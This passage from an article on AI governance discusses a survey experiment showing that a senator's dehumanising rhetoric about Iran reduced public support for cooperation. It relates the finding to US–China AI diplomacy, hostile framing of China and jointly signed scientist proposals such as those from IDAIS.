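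The researchers randomly varied the senator's party and what he had said earlier about Iran. In one version, he had said only that the United States should never cooperate with Iran. In the other, he had called its government a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and compared an agreement with it to an agreement with the devil. Participants then rated their support for cooperation from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

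| Republican senator's earlier words | Average support | Strongly support | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opposition only | 2.85 | 20% | 7% |
| Dehumanising description | 2.45 | 9% | 16% |

The percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. The hostile words cut strong support by more than half, even though the senator had since dropped them and the security reason for cooperating was the same. The effect was weaker for a Democrat. Ghosn and Bayram report a difference of four percentage points, but they compare the hostile Democrat with the milder Republican. When the hostile Democrat is compared with the milder Democrat, their coefficients suggest an effect a little over a third as large as the Republican's.

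A reader's letter in The Straits Times cited a study with this finding to criticise Amodei's September essay. The comparison is only partly fair. Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger", which is hostile to Beijing but does not describe Chinese people as less than human. The senator's harsher statement also accused Iran of wanting to take over the Middle East, so some participants may have reacted to that accusation rather than to the dehumanising language. As the letter acknowledges, the study was also about the public, not the political leaders who would decide whether to cooperate.

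*Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* similarly reports an experiment in which reading about China as a threat increased Americans' support for hawkish foreign policy. The paper also examines how such stories increase resentment of Asian Americans.

The finding complicates McGuire's strategy, in which politicians would spend years describing China as a threat to justify the controls and then ask the public to support an agreement. Winning that support would still be possible. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later signed a missile treaty with it.

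People also judge a proposal by who makes it. Ghosn and Bayram cite a 1990 experiment in which Americans liked a disarmament plan better when they thought it came from Reagan than from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Proposals from groups such as IDAIS may be harder for either public to dismiss as the other country's plan, because Chinese and Western scientists sign them together.
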